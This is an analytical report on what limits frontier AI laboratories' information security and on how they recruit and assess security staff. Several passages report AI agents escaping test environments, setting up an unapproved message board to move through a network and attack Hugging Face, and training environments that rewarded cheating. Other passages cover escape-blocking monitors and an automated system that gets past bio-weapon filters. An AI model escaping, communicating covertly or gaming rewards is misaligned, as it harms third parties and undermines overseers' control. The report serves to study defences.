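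Training also responds slowly when demand falls. Postings for penetration testers fell by nearly half between 2025 and 2026, according to Help Net Security. Somebody who began a three-year course in 2023 because of reports of a shortage would have finished in 2026, when far fewer of those jobs were being advertised.

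## Whether staff, priorities or time limit laboratories' security

People who want laboratories to be more secure often say that the main obstacle is a lack of suitable staff. Chaver, for example, thinks that work on securing AI infrastructure mostly lacks people with the right experience. The full argument runs as follows:

1. Laboratories' security falls short of the threat.
2. Closing the gap takes specialists.
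3. Specialists are scarce, even at the pay laboratories offer.
4. Nothing else can do the specialists' work.
5. So a shortage of staff is what limits laboratories' security.

Training and recruiting security staff is one of the best ways to protect frontier models if a shortage of staff is the main limit on laboratories' security. If priorities or time matter more, the same effort might achieve more by changing executives' decisions or by getting companies to order slow-to-build equipment earlier.

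### How far security falls short

In 2022, Anthropic's security team had two part-time members. One was Jeffrey Ladish, who now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) said the team had grown to a few dozen people two years later and planned to double soon. He still guessed that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, where a well-resourced criminal group might succeed in stealing the weights and a leading state that made the theft a priority almost certainly would.

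That guess is nearly three years old, but the intrusions of 2026 suggest that the gap remains, at least for research code and internal messages. Laboratories also face a growing threat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by early April the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were running autonomous agents on a scale older monitoring methods could not handle, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. So a security team can grow more than tenfold in two years and still fall behind.

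The size of the gap depends on the attacker. A laboratory that only wants to stop criminals may need a year of hard work, while one that wants to stop a leading state's top-priority operation needs equipment that nobody sells yet. The two goals also require different people.

### What only specialists can do

An organisation that wants advice on encrypting its cloud servers can usually find a consultant who has done it many times. It is much harder to find someone who can work out how a foreign intelligence agency would attack a laboratory, design partly custom defences, and judge how much inconvenience researchers will accept before they look for ways around the rules.

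Chaver says three kinds of people are especially scarce: mid-career security engineers from frontier developers, the largest cloud companies or national security; people who know the hardware and software of AI computing clusters in depth; and people who can write standards and persuade an industry to adopt them. She estimates that about 120 people have done significant work on the problems she considers most neglected, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full-time.

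That estimate is much narrower than a count of laboratories' security staff. Chaver calls her investigation relatively shallow, and her list of problems includes some that a laboratory's security team may never work on, such as verifying how other people use their chips. Anthropic's 2025 policy implied that a company of 3,000 would need 150 to 300 people on security and related tasks, which is more than Chaver's total for the whole field. Her figure is better evidence of how few people are inventing new defences than of how few can run existing ones.

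The specialists also look scarcer if an employer wants every skill in one person. Suppose there are 200,000 security engineers, of whom 5 percent have defended a network against a state and 2 percent know AI clusters well. If the two kinds of experience are unrelated, only 200 people have both. But 10,000 have the first and 4,000 the second, so a laboratory willing to put people from both groups on the same team can choose from almost 14,000. It would still need a few people who understand both subjects well enough to settle disagreements between the others.

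Much of the work of closing the gap does not require rare skills at all. Anthropic made security a company-wide priority in April 2026. According to Anthropic, the results included:

- fewer people and programs with permanent access to weights or customer data
- computing clusters that block all outgoing traffic by default
- internal services that check each other's identity before they communicate
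- the removal of old configurations and shared services.

These measures are all well known. Security specialists have to decide which ones matter most and check the results, but the engineer who built an internal service is often the best person to change it. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link" and concludes that it has to get many small things right. Doing so requires many competent people with enough time.

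One of Ladish's examples supports this. In 2022, Lapsus$, a hacking group he described with slight exaggeration as teenagers, stole source code and the login details of 71,000 employees from the chip company Nvidia. The group got in by tricking people and did not need any unpublished software flaws. Nvidia could presumably afford excellent specialists, but fairly ordinary protections failed.

His other example is the F-35 fighter aircraft. The United States spent more than $50 billion on its intellectual property alone and had strong reason to protect it. According to Ladish, China stole many of the designs anyway, partly by breaking into less secure contractors and using their access to reach others. The US government employs many of the specialists that laboratories would like to hire, so employing them is not enough when dozens of suppliers hold parts of the designs.

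### Whether the specialists are scarce at any price

Laboratories can outbid almost any other employer. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Hiring another 300 security specialists at a total cost of $1 million each per year would cost the company $300 million a year, less than 0.4 percent of that sum. If 300 suitable people would accept such an offer, not making it would be a matter of priorities.

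A security post advertised at $500,000 may be empty because nobody has the skills, because the company turns away people who could learn them within a year, or because the last person to hold it left a month ago. A high salary therefore doesn't show whether qualified people exist. Better evidence would be how long posts stay open, how many qualified people apply and how many decline an offer, but companies mostly keep that information private.

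The effect of higher pay also depends on where the recruits come from. If OpenAI hires ten specialists from Anthropic, the two companies together are no safer, whereas hiring them from banks and cloud companies gives frontier developers as a group ten more people. Two of the backgrounds on Chaver's list, large cloud companies and national security, are outside the laboratories, so laboratories can probably still recruit more people from outside.

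Even an unlimited budget would not let a laboratory hire all the security staff it needs at once. New staff need training from colleagues who know the systems, which interrupts those colleagues' own work. A company that hired 300 security staff in a few months, with hurried background checks, would also make it easier for a foreign agent to get one of these jobs, which come with unusually wide access.

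Anthropic's roadmap provides the best public evidence that resources are tight even within security work. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research, including a test of extremely isolated research environments, from 15 May to 30 September so that it could use the same resources to speed up the general hardening of its systems. The company had made security its top priority a month earlier but still couldn't do both on schedule. In the roadmap, Anthropic does not say whether the resources were specialists, ordinary engineers or machines, but people were probably a large part of them.

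### Employees' complaints about OpenAI's priorities

The strongest reason to doubt that a shortage of staff is the main limit is that some employees say their leaders had other priorities. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about security since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. According to the report, which The Indian Express republished in November 2026, staff took these concerns to top executives and the board. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

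Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including sandboxes, the closed environments in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified the tools for their own work, and nobody consistently checked whether the changes had created weaknesses. This complaint is especially relevant because OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

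An OpenAI spokesperson, Elana Widmann, called the company one of the most targeted organisations in the world and said the recent actions of its security programme "show that program doing its job". The company also said that it now conducts regular security reviews of its internal tools. In its reported reply, the company did not dispute that such reviews were missing earlier. OpenAI's current head of information security, Dane Stuckey, joined in October 2024, so some of the complaints concern a period before he was in charge.

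The five people who gave these accounts are anonymous, and employees who were satisfied with the company's security had little reason to talk to a reporter about it. Colleagues could also mistake a security team that is too small to review every sandbox for one whose managers don't care about sandboxes. Will DePue's claim that AI leaders can't sacrifice speed for security is more direct evidence of priorities, but it is one former researcher's view of the industry.

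How laboratories treat employees who give warnings could also affect security, because managers can't act on problems that employees are afraid to report. After the 2023 intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo saying that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. The company dismissed him in the spring of 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI denied any connection between the dismissal and the memo, and that another news outlet attributed the dismissal to an alleged leak to journalists. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, but the dismissal may have discouraged other employees from giving warnings even if the memo had nothing to do with it.

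Two later disputes concern safety in general more than information security. In October 2026, three dismissed employees said that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left and wrote that the company tends to fix problems only after they appear. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he wants laboratories to learn from nuclear engineers and aviation experts, who build in redundancy before an accident. His criticism fits the missing sandbox reviews, though he was not writing about theft.

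### What happened when priorities changed

Both companies quickly found people to do security work after they changed their priorities, which suggests that a lack of people was not the whole problem.

In August 2026, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security, where they found serious issues. Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, reassigned them and has since taken charge of an initiative to secure the company's internal systems. The engineers already worked at OpenAI, and it could have asked at least some of them to look for these issues before July, so OpenAI's priorities limited its security in this case.

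It may matter that a product executive led this effort. The person who sets a product team's deadlines can order it to rebuild something, whereas a head of security can only ask. If a lack of authority was the problem at OpenAI, more security specialists would have found more flaws, but not many more would have been fixed.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic temporarily assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved temporarily from training new models to working on security and safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and Anthropic says most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent three months on this, they contributed about 37 person-years of work. A new team of 37 specialists would have needed a year to do as much, plus the time to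 hire them.

A defender of the staffing argument can answer that product engineers achieved less than these numbers suggest. Anthropic's engineers needed direction from the security team, which had also proposed the effort. Without enough specialists to plan and check the work, 150 inexperienced engineers could create as many weaknesses as they remove. OpenAI's engineers may also have found serious issues in August partly because AI tools for finding them had improved since the previous year.

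Anthropic's own account gives this answer some support. The company admits that its spring effort overlooked the environments in which it tests its models, especially those that outside organisations run. Claude models entered three organisations' systems from such an environment between April and July. The 150 engineers could fix only the problems that somebody had thought to list. In October, Cathedral still found a way into Anthropic's business systems through flaws in software from outside suppliers.

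Temporary assignments also leave the security team no larger once they end. When engineers return to their products, they start adding features and access permissions again, and the team has to check these additions. After Reuters asked about its security in November, OpenAI announced its "next internal security sprint". Repeated sprints can fix accumulated problems, but a company that needs one every few months may have too few people working on security the rest of the time.

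### Anthropic's training delay

A company can also give its security staff more time by delaying other work. Anthropic was due to start pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model in November 2026. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company postponed this by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

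Anthropic is also reassigning staff during the delay. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei said that dozens of employees had already switched to work on security, safeguards or alignment and that more than 100 others would follow. He did not say how many of them would work on security. If 50 did, they would do roughly as much work in six weeks as one person does in six years. Staff and time can partly replace each other in this way if the work can be divided.

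Six weeks is short compared with the year RAND allows for most of its urgent measures. It may be enough to finish projects already under way, such as the restricted clusters Anthropic is building, but not to start a new kind of data centre. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. That condition matters more than the six weeks, provided Anthropic applies it even when a competitor is about to release something better.

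There is some reason to doubt that it would. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. The delay was also less damaging than it might have been. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced it. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but they evidently did not see it as a disaster.

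The progress lost to a delay is harder to judge. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before. But a company that moves twice as fast can wait six weeks and still be well ahead of its old schedule.

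### How much of the work AI can do

AI now does part of the security specialists' work, which seems to weaken the claim that nothing else can do it. According to Help Net Security, AI systems at OpenAI sort almost all initial security alerts before an analyst sees them. Some kinds of alert also trigger limited automatic responses. People remain responsible for high-impact decisions.

Using AI to sort security alerts can save a lot of routine work. Suppose a laboratory gets 10,000 alerts a day and an analyst needs five minutes to dismiss a harmless one. Sorting them all by hand would take more than 800 hours a day, or about 100 full-time analysts. If AI passes on only 1 percent and an analyst spends 20 minutes on each of those, the work falls to about 33 hours a day, or four or five analysts. The saving is real only if the AI rarely dismisses an alert that matters. Such mistakes could go unnoticed,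 because nobody looks at most of the alerts it dismisses.

OpenAI's experience shows that the remaining staff have to judge alerts correctly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June 2026. Staff traced the suspicious activity to AI agents that had set up their own message board and were using it to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to be stopped, and two weeks later agents attacked Hugging Face.

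In this case the tool detected something, and staff were available to investigate and found the cause. More analysts or faster sorting would not have changed the outcome. A more experienced person might have stopped the test, but so might an ordinary analyst with a clear rule that agents must never communicate in unapproved ways. Such a rule takes little effort to write, but managers have to support the people who apply it. It also matters whether on-call staff can stop an important experiment without having to justify themselves to its owners the next morning.

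Reviewers at Anthropic made a similar mistake. Automatic checks flagged model training environments that rewarded cheating, but they sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. The company is now tightening the rules for dismissing warnings.

One response is to let software make more of the decisions. After the July incidents, Anthropic built an AI filter that monitors models during tests. If a model seems to be trying to escape or unexpectedly gets access to the internet, the filter blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person. This works well for tests because a false alarm means little more than repeating a run. On a service with millions of customers, each false alarm could cause an expensive failure, so a company has more reason to keep a person in charge.

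Some of the most impressive results for AI concern a different kind of security, a model's resistance to harmful prompts. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on an automated system that looks for ways to get forbidden information about biological weapons past the company's filters. Compared with outside experts who had competed for rewards, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took a day or two, while the human competition had taken weeks or months. This is strong evidence that AI can replace people who test models in this way, but much weaker evidence that it can find a bribed employee or decide which supplier to trust.

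### The work that AI creates

AI also gives security staff more to do. It finds flaws quickly, but someone has to decide which ones matter, repair them and check that the repairs don't break anything. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that ChatGPT Work, one of the company's AI agents, took about 15 minutes to find 13 flaws in his personal website and another hour to fix them. Repairs take more work in a system that serves millions of people, where engineers also have to test each change, agree on it with the owners of connected systems and choose a time to install it.

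Suppose a laboratory's engineers can repair 400 flaws a month, and AI raises the number reported to them from 100 a month to 1,000. The backlog of known flaws then grows by 600 a month and reaches 3,600 after half a year. The laboratory is still safer than before, because the flaws were already there and its engineers can now repair the worst ones first. But attackers can use similar tools. According to OpenAI, open-weight models with hacking abilities are only a few months behind the best closed ones. The laboratory therefore has perhaps a few months to repair the flaws its own model finds before many other people can find them too.

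Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments. By the spring of 2026, it was producing them faster than it could check them. A person had to judge each one that the automatic system flagged, and staff could not keep up. In April, the company stopped all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During that time, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments and reinstated those only after repairs. Anthropic could not clear the backlog with new staff or better AI alone and had to stop adding to it.

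Laboratories also need to supervise their own AI agents. A company that runs thousands of agents has thousands of users that operate around the clock, may have wide permissions and sometimes do things nobody asked for. Other AI systems can do much of the monitoring, but engineers have to build those systems and check that the agents can't mislead them.

AI seems to reduce the need for people who sort alerts and look for common flaws, and to increase the need for people who can decide what to do about them. Those decisions require experience that people used to gain by sorting alerts. A laboratory may therefore need fewer security staff in total but find it even harder to hire the ones it needs.

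### Delays that more people cannot shorten

Shielded buildings and chips with new security features take years to prepare, so a company that orders them too late cannot make up the time by hiring more people. Ladish repeated RAND's suggestion that the research needed for SL5 might take five years, and guessed that reaching SL5 could cost about a third of an AI company's total budget. He considered both figures uncertain.

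A cost that high would again make priorities the main limit on security. Ladish thought companies had enough reason of their own to reach SL3, and in some cases SL4, because their models are valuable property. He did not expect them to reach SL5 without government involvement, since a company that spent a third of its budget on security would fall behind competitors that didn't. Hiring more specialists would not remove that disadvantage, and executives might not approve most of what the specialists proposed.

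Chaver describes a related problem outside the laboratories. Policy researchers propose new protections, but few organisations turn the proposals into working technology. A start-up could do this, but it needs customers now, and laboratories currently want to buy far less security than SL5 would require. An engineer who could build products for SL5 may reasonably choose to work on something that customers already want.

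Estimates of the time needed can also change once work begins. In May 2026, after initial discussions, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had prototyped its main research work under extreme security rules and planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future, so it had apparently become more optimistic about at least part of the problem. It may still be years away from SL5, because the prototype mostly measured how much the rules would slow people down and did not include matching physical protection.

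The events of 2026 suggest that priorities limited protection against criminals more than staff did, since both companies made rapid progress with engineers they already had. To protect against leading intelligence agencies, a laboratory needs experienced specialists, who are probably scarce. But it also needs years of preparation and a willingness to accept slower research, and hiring cannot replace either.

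### Whether laboratories take staff from others who need them

Any specialist a laboratory hires leaves another job, and some of those jobs also protect the public. Government pay scales usually can't match a laboratory's offer. Hospitals, water companies and small charities have even less to spend, and an attack on a hospital can kill people much sooner than the theft of a model could.

Hiring by AI laboratories would probably have little effect on other employers' supply of ordinary security staff. If five laboratories each hired 200 more people, those 1,000 people would be less than 1 percent of the security workforce of the United Kingdom alone. Many qualified people are also looking for work after recent layoffs, so some of the new hires might not come from other employers.

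The effect could be much larger when laboratories hire people who know how foreign intelligence agencies operate. A government team of 20 that loses four such people loses a fifth of its experience, and their replacements may need years to learn the work. Research organisations that develop future protections also want people with this background. Laboratories tend to give their security staff urgent, short-term work, so hiring these people could delay research that the laboratories will need in a few years.

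The government still gets some benefit when staff leave an agency for a laboratory. American officials want to keep foreign agencies from stealing AI models, and a former intelligence officer at OpenAI works on preventing such theft. Staff can also return to government with a better understanding of AI, although a large pay gap makes this less likely. Smaller organisations benefit if laboratories share the flaws they find in widely used software and the fixes for them, as Brockman has urged AI companies and others to do.

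Whether hiring a security specialist from another employer makes the public safer depends on what the specialist was doing before. Recruiting someone who defended an advertising company probably does, but recruiting the only experienced defender of a regional power grid may not. Companies have little reason to consider this when they make an offer. They could reduce the problem by training more of their own staff. If Anthropic had persuaded 30 of its 150 reassigned engineers to stay in security, it would have gained as many people as its entire security team had in early 2024, without taking anyone from an agency or a hospital.

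## How laboratories recruit security staff and judge their skill

A laboratory that wants 30 more people in security, whether it recruits them or retrains its own engineers, first has to decide who is qualified. A person is qualified for a job, in the most practical sense, if they can do its main tasks well enough with the supervision the employer can give them. This definition can include a self-taught programmer and exclude someone with five certificates. It is more useful than the one recruiters often use, which is having the degree, certificate or years of experience listed in a job advertisement. It does not cover trustworthiness, which is assessed in vetting.

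Before an employer can test applicants, it needs to work out which tasks matter and what skills they require. Psychologists call this job analysis. "Protect the weights" is too vague to test, but an employer can easily test whether an applicant can tell from a set of logs if an employee copied a file.

### What four jobs require

Job advertisements are the best public evidence of what laboratories look for, although companies also write them to attract applicants. Four show how much the jobs differ: OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Detection & Response*, OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* and Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence*. The two Anthropic postings were online in early 2026 and may have closed since.

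The last column of the table gives the closest matches in the NICE framework, a catalogue of security work that NIST publishes so that employers and colleges can use the same terms. The framework lists tasks and the knowledge and skills they require, and groups them into "work roles".

| Job | Main tasks | Experience requested | Base salary | Closest NICE roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security (OpenAI) | Build protections for hardware, networks and stored weights | A record of large projects; no number of years | $266,000–$445,000 | Cybersecurity Architecture; Secure Systems Development |
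| Detection and response (Anthropic) | Write detection tools, investigate incidents, be on call | 3 years in software engineering or 5 in detection or incident work | $300,000–$405,000 | Defensive Cybersecurity; Incident Response |
| Simulated attack (OpenAI) | Break into AI agent products, prove that flaws are real, help repair them | 7 years of testing security by attack | $347,000–$490,000 | Vulnerability Analysis; Software Security Assessment |
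| Insider risk (Anthropic) | Investigate suspected misuse, analyse logs, interview employees | 8 years in investigations, 5 of them with interviewing | $245,000–$305,000 | Insider Threat Analysis |

None of the four jobs fits neatly into one NICE role. The infrastructure engineer has to secure everything from the firmware of a single server to the software that manages whole clusters, work that many companies would divide among several teams. NICE's Vulnerability Analysis role largely involves checking systems for known weaknesses, while OpenAI wants someone who can find new ones, including flaws that arise only when a model, its tools and the surrounding software interact. The interviewing in Anthropic's insider-risk job resembles part of NICE's Cybercrime Investigation role.

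Comparing a position with the framework can therefore show an employer that it is trying to fill two jobs with one person. The employer still has to decide how well that person must do each task.

Jobs with similar titles can require different skills. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* must be able to write scripts, tune detection rules and supply evidence to the personnel and legal departments. Anthropic's investigator also analyses logs, but questions employees in person as well. A former detective might be excellent at the Anthropic job but unable to do the one at OpenAI.

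Only the insider-risk advertisement mentions a certificate, a fraud examiner's credential, which it lists as an advantage. Anthropic asks for a degree or equivalent experience in both of its advertisements, while OpenAI doesn't mention degrees in its own. In all four, the companies ask for people who can explain technical matters clearly. Anthropic tells prospective investigators that they don't need previous experience in AI, but OpenAI wants the person it hires to simulate attacks to have worked on the security of AI systems, which makes that pool of applicants much smaller.

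### Where recruits come from

Large technology firms are an obvious source of recruits because they run systems on a similar scale. OpenAI's job running simulated attacks requires experience of testing at least one of the largest cloud platforms, preferably Microsoft's Azure. People from these firms are used to systems where a small change can affect millions of users. But a large firm may have a separate team for each layer of its systems, so a recruit may know very little beyond the one layer they specialized in.

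Penetration testers at security consultancies see many clients' systems and write reports that clients can act on. Fewer employers are advertising for such testers than a year ago, so laboratories should find them easier to hire. But consultants often finish a job before the client fixes anything, and OpenAI asks for people who have helped fix the flaws they found. Laboratories also recruit from government, including the intelligence agencies, mostly for work on insider and physical threats.

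Some applicants come through groups concerned about the risks of AI. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a job site for people who want their careers to do as much good as possible, has listed Anthropic's insider-risk job. Chaver directs security engineers to Heron, an organisation that gives career advice in information security, and to grants from Coefficient Giving that help people move into the field. These routes probably produce motivated applicants, but motivation does not replace experience of dealing with an intrusion.

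Hacking contests are another source of recruits. In a typical "capture the flag" contest, players break into a deliberately flawed system and find a hidden piece of text that proves they succeeded. Anthropic counts playing in or building such contests as an advantage for applicants to a research post on AI and security.

The last source of security staff is the laboratory's own engineers. When OpenAI moved a quarter of its engineers to security work, they used the company's coding agent, Codex, to analyse reported flaws, recreate them in a controlled setting and develop repairs, according to India TV News' *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws*. These tasks make up much of a product security engineer's job. The company has also watched these engineers work for months or years, so it can judge their skill better than it could from any interview. But they may know little about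 how attackers choose their targets or hide their activity.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider who reports a security flaw. OpenAI's programme initially offered between $200 and $20,000 (*Bug Bounty Program*). In March 2025, OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000.

In November 2026, OpenAI raised its rewards again. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that a critical flaw in a main product now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses. The maximum for an exceptional flaw is still $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws have more than quadrupled on average. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives one of OpenAI's examples, in which the reward for a way to take over a ChatGPT account with one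 click rises from $6,500 to $51,577.

Even at these rates, few people could live as well from bounties as from a job. Someone would need to find about 12 critical flaws a year, at the full $30,000 each, to match the lowest base salary for OpenAI's simulated attacker job. Bounties are better at attracting people who already have a job, live in another country or don't want to be employees. OpenAI's new loyalty scheme encourages them to keep reporting flaws by offering bonuses that rise over five tiers. It also gives the company a growing record of each person's work, which it could use to choose people to hire.

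A bounty record is good evidence of skill because it shows that someone found real flaws in a real system. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards*, a job listing for testing the company's safeguards against misuse, requires "a public body of work", such as published flaws, blog posts and bounty reports. That may suit a job testing defences from outside, but it would be a poor rule for most security jobs. Someone who has spent ten years responding to intrusions at a bank can't publish the details, and a bounty hunter may never have had to design a network or calm an angry researcher.

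Bounties also create work for the people who check the reports. According to Clubic, the open-source project curl ended its bounty programme in January 2026 because it received too many unreliable reports, some written with AI. OpenAI pays a 15 percent bonus for a demonstration that its engineers can reproduce. OpenAI has not presented the bonus as a response to bad reports, but the bonus should help with them because a working demonstration is much harder to fake than a description.

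OpenAI runs a separate bounty, announced in March (OpenAI, 2026), for misuse and safety problems that may not count as security flaws. A good record in that programme is weak evidence that someone can break into a server.

### Hiring a team from outside

On the same day it announced the higher bounties, OpenAI said it would work with Cathedral Systems, the start-up that had broken into Anthropic's business systems a month earlier. Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for flaws alongside OpenAI's staff and check that repairs work. Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, says in TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* that OpenAI is setting "an important example" by working with outside firms.

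Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic was in effect a public work sample, though it succeeded only through flaws in suppliers' software. Anthropic's complaints about Cathedral's conduct gave OpenAI reason to investigate the firm before giving it any access, because an outside tester learns where a laboratory is weak.

An outside team can start much sooner than 20 new employees, and it isn't used to the company's habits. But it takes much of what it learns with it when the contract ends, so OpenAI's own engineers still have to understand the findings well enough to prevent similar mistakes.

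### What predictive validity means

The predictive validity of a selection method is the correlation between the scores it gives applicants and their later performance at work. A method with a validity of 0 is no better than choosing at random, and one with a validity of 1 would rank people perfectly.

The main recent estimates of how well hiring methods predict job performance come from Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. They re-examined the pooled results of decades of studies and found that earlier summaries, including a famous one by Schmidt and Hunter (1998), had overstated how well many methods work.

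The error came from a correction that is often reasonable. If a company hires only the half of its applicants with the best test scores, the scores of the people it hires vary less, so the link between score and performance looks weaker among them than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards, in this example by about 67 percent. But in about 80 percent of the studies, researchers tested existing employees, whom the company had usually chosen in some other way. These employees' scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores, so the right correction was usually under 10 percent. The earlier summaries had applied the large correction to all the studies.

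The table gives the old and new estimates listed in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Validity varies between workplaces, and in about a tenth of them it falls below the value in the fourth column. The last column uses the new average to show how often the higher-scoring of two random applicants is the better performer. For a validity of *r*, this is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

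| Method | 1998 estimate | New estimate | Value in the weakest tenth of workplaces | Better performer has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | Below 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | Below 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | Below 0.21 | 61% |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31, later 0.23 | Below 0.13 | 60%, later 57% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | Below −0.01 | 56% |
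| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | Below −0.07 | 52% |

Even the best single method is right less than two-thirds of the time, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Combining methods helps. Sackett and colleagues found an average validity of 0.47 across all possible combinations of five common methods, compared with 0.51 under the older figures.

Other psychologists dispute the new estimates. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* argues that the vast majority of studies of existing employees need a correction and that many contain the information to make one. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objects that Sackett's group did not account for job complexity. Security engineering is complex work, so the average for all jobs may understate how well ability tests predict performance in it. *In defence of cognitive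 ability testing*, by Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), continued the dispute.

The disagreement matters a lot for ability tests but little for most of a laboratory's choices. In both sets of figures, structured interviews predict job performance much better than unstructured ones, and years of experience predict it poorly.

### How far the figures apply to security work

These are averages across many occupations and don't include separate figures for security. They are based on overall job performance, which is unusually hard to judge in this field. A security engineer whose company has no known intrusions for a year may have done excellent work, been lucky, or missed an intruder. If managers can't tell good work from luck, a study at their company would find a low validity even for a very good test.

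Average performance may also be the wrong thing to select for. An incident responder who handles 99 routine alerts well but dismisses the hundredth, an attack by a state, would get good ratings until someone discovered the mistake. A laboratory might reasonably prefer a slower analyst who rarely dismisses anything important, but it cannot learn from a general study which test identifies that person.

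Sackett and colleagues found that methods based on the specific job usually predict performance better than measures of general traits. This probably holds for security too, as there is no obvious reason why it should be different. The exact ranking of methods is less certain to carry over. Structured interviews predict performance best on average, but their quality varies so much that work samples and job knowledge tests do slightly better in the weakest tenth of workplaces. A laboratory that doubts its interviewers' skill therefore has some reason to rely more on work samples and job knowledge tests.

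### CVs, certificates and interviews

A CV lists what an applicant claims to have done, and many employers reduce it to years of experience, a number that is almost useless for ranking people. The studies don't show that beginners are as good as veterans, because they compared people who were mostly qualified enough to have the job. But someone who has investigated one serious intrusion may well have learned more than someone who watched a quiet network for eight years. Employers would do better to ask what the applicant did, what went wrong and who can confirm it. Anthropic's detection job accepts either of two kinds of experience, which is more sensible than requiring eight years of one.

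Sackett's table does not include certificates, and their value depends on the exam. The CISSP, a widely held certificate from ISC2, requires a mostly multiple-choice exam, which resembles a job knowledge test, and usually five years of paid experience. The exam for the OSCP, from the training company OffSec, resembles a work sample. Candidates have almost 24 hours to break into a set of machines and another day to write a report.

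Knowledge tests do at least as well as practical exams on average, so the general figures don't support a strong preference for practical exams, although many security engineers respect them more. Either kind of certificate is less informative than a test the employer sets itself, because a certificate shows only that someone passed, perhaps years ago and after several attempts, and the questions may have little to do with AI clusters. Certificates are most useful for applicants who have no other way to show what they know.

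In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind and forms an overall impression. In a structured one, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. A good question for an infrastructure engineer might be: "Tell me about a time a security measure you introduced stopped colleagues from doing their work. What did you do?" The scale could give one point for forcing the measure through, three for granting an exception, and five for finding out what the colleagues needed and changing the design.

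Structuring interviews takes very little effort and is probably the easiest improvement available to an employer that still relies on informal conversations. Interviewers may find structured interviews dull and miss the freedom to pursue an interesting answer, but they can still ask follow-up questions if they give every applicant a similar chance to explain.

### Work samples, contests and references

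A work sample has to resemble the job. For an infrastructure engineer, it could be a design review in which the applicant gets a diagram of a fictional cluster, spends an hour finding its most serious weaknesses, and then chooses which two to fix first on a limited budget. The choice matters as much as the list, because most applicants can list many possible weaknesses.

An incident exercise is a suitable test for applicants to detection and response roles. The applicant learns that a test machine is sending unexpected messages to other machines at night, asks for whatever logs they want, and has to decide whether to stop an important experiment while its owner objects. The staff on call at OpenAI faced roughly this decision in June 2026 and let the test continue. Interviewers should score the applicant's questions and reasoning as well as the final decision, because someone who always stops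 the experiment would get the right answer without using any judgement.

An applicant for a job simulating attacks can examine a deliberately flawed program and write a report. Someone applying to investigate insider risk can interview an actor playing an employee who has an unusual pattern of downloads and an innocent explanation. This interview tests whether the applicant can find out the truth without treating the employee as guilty.

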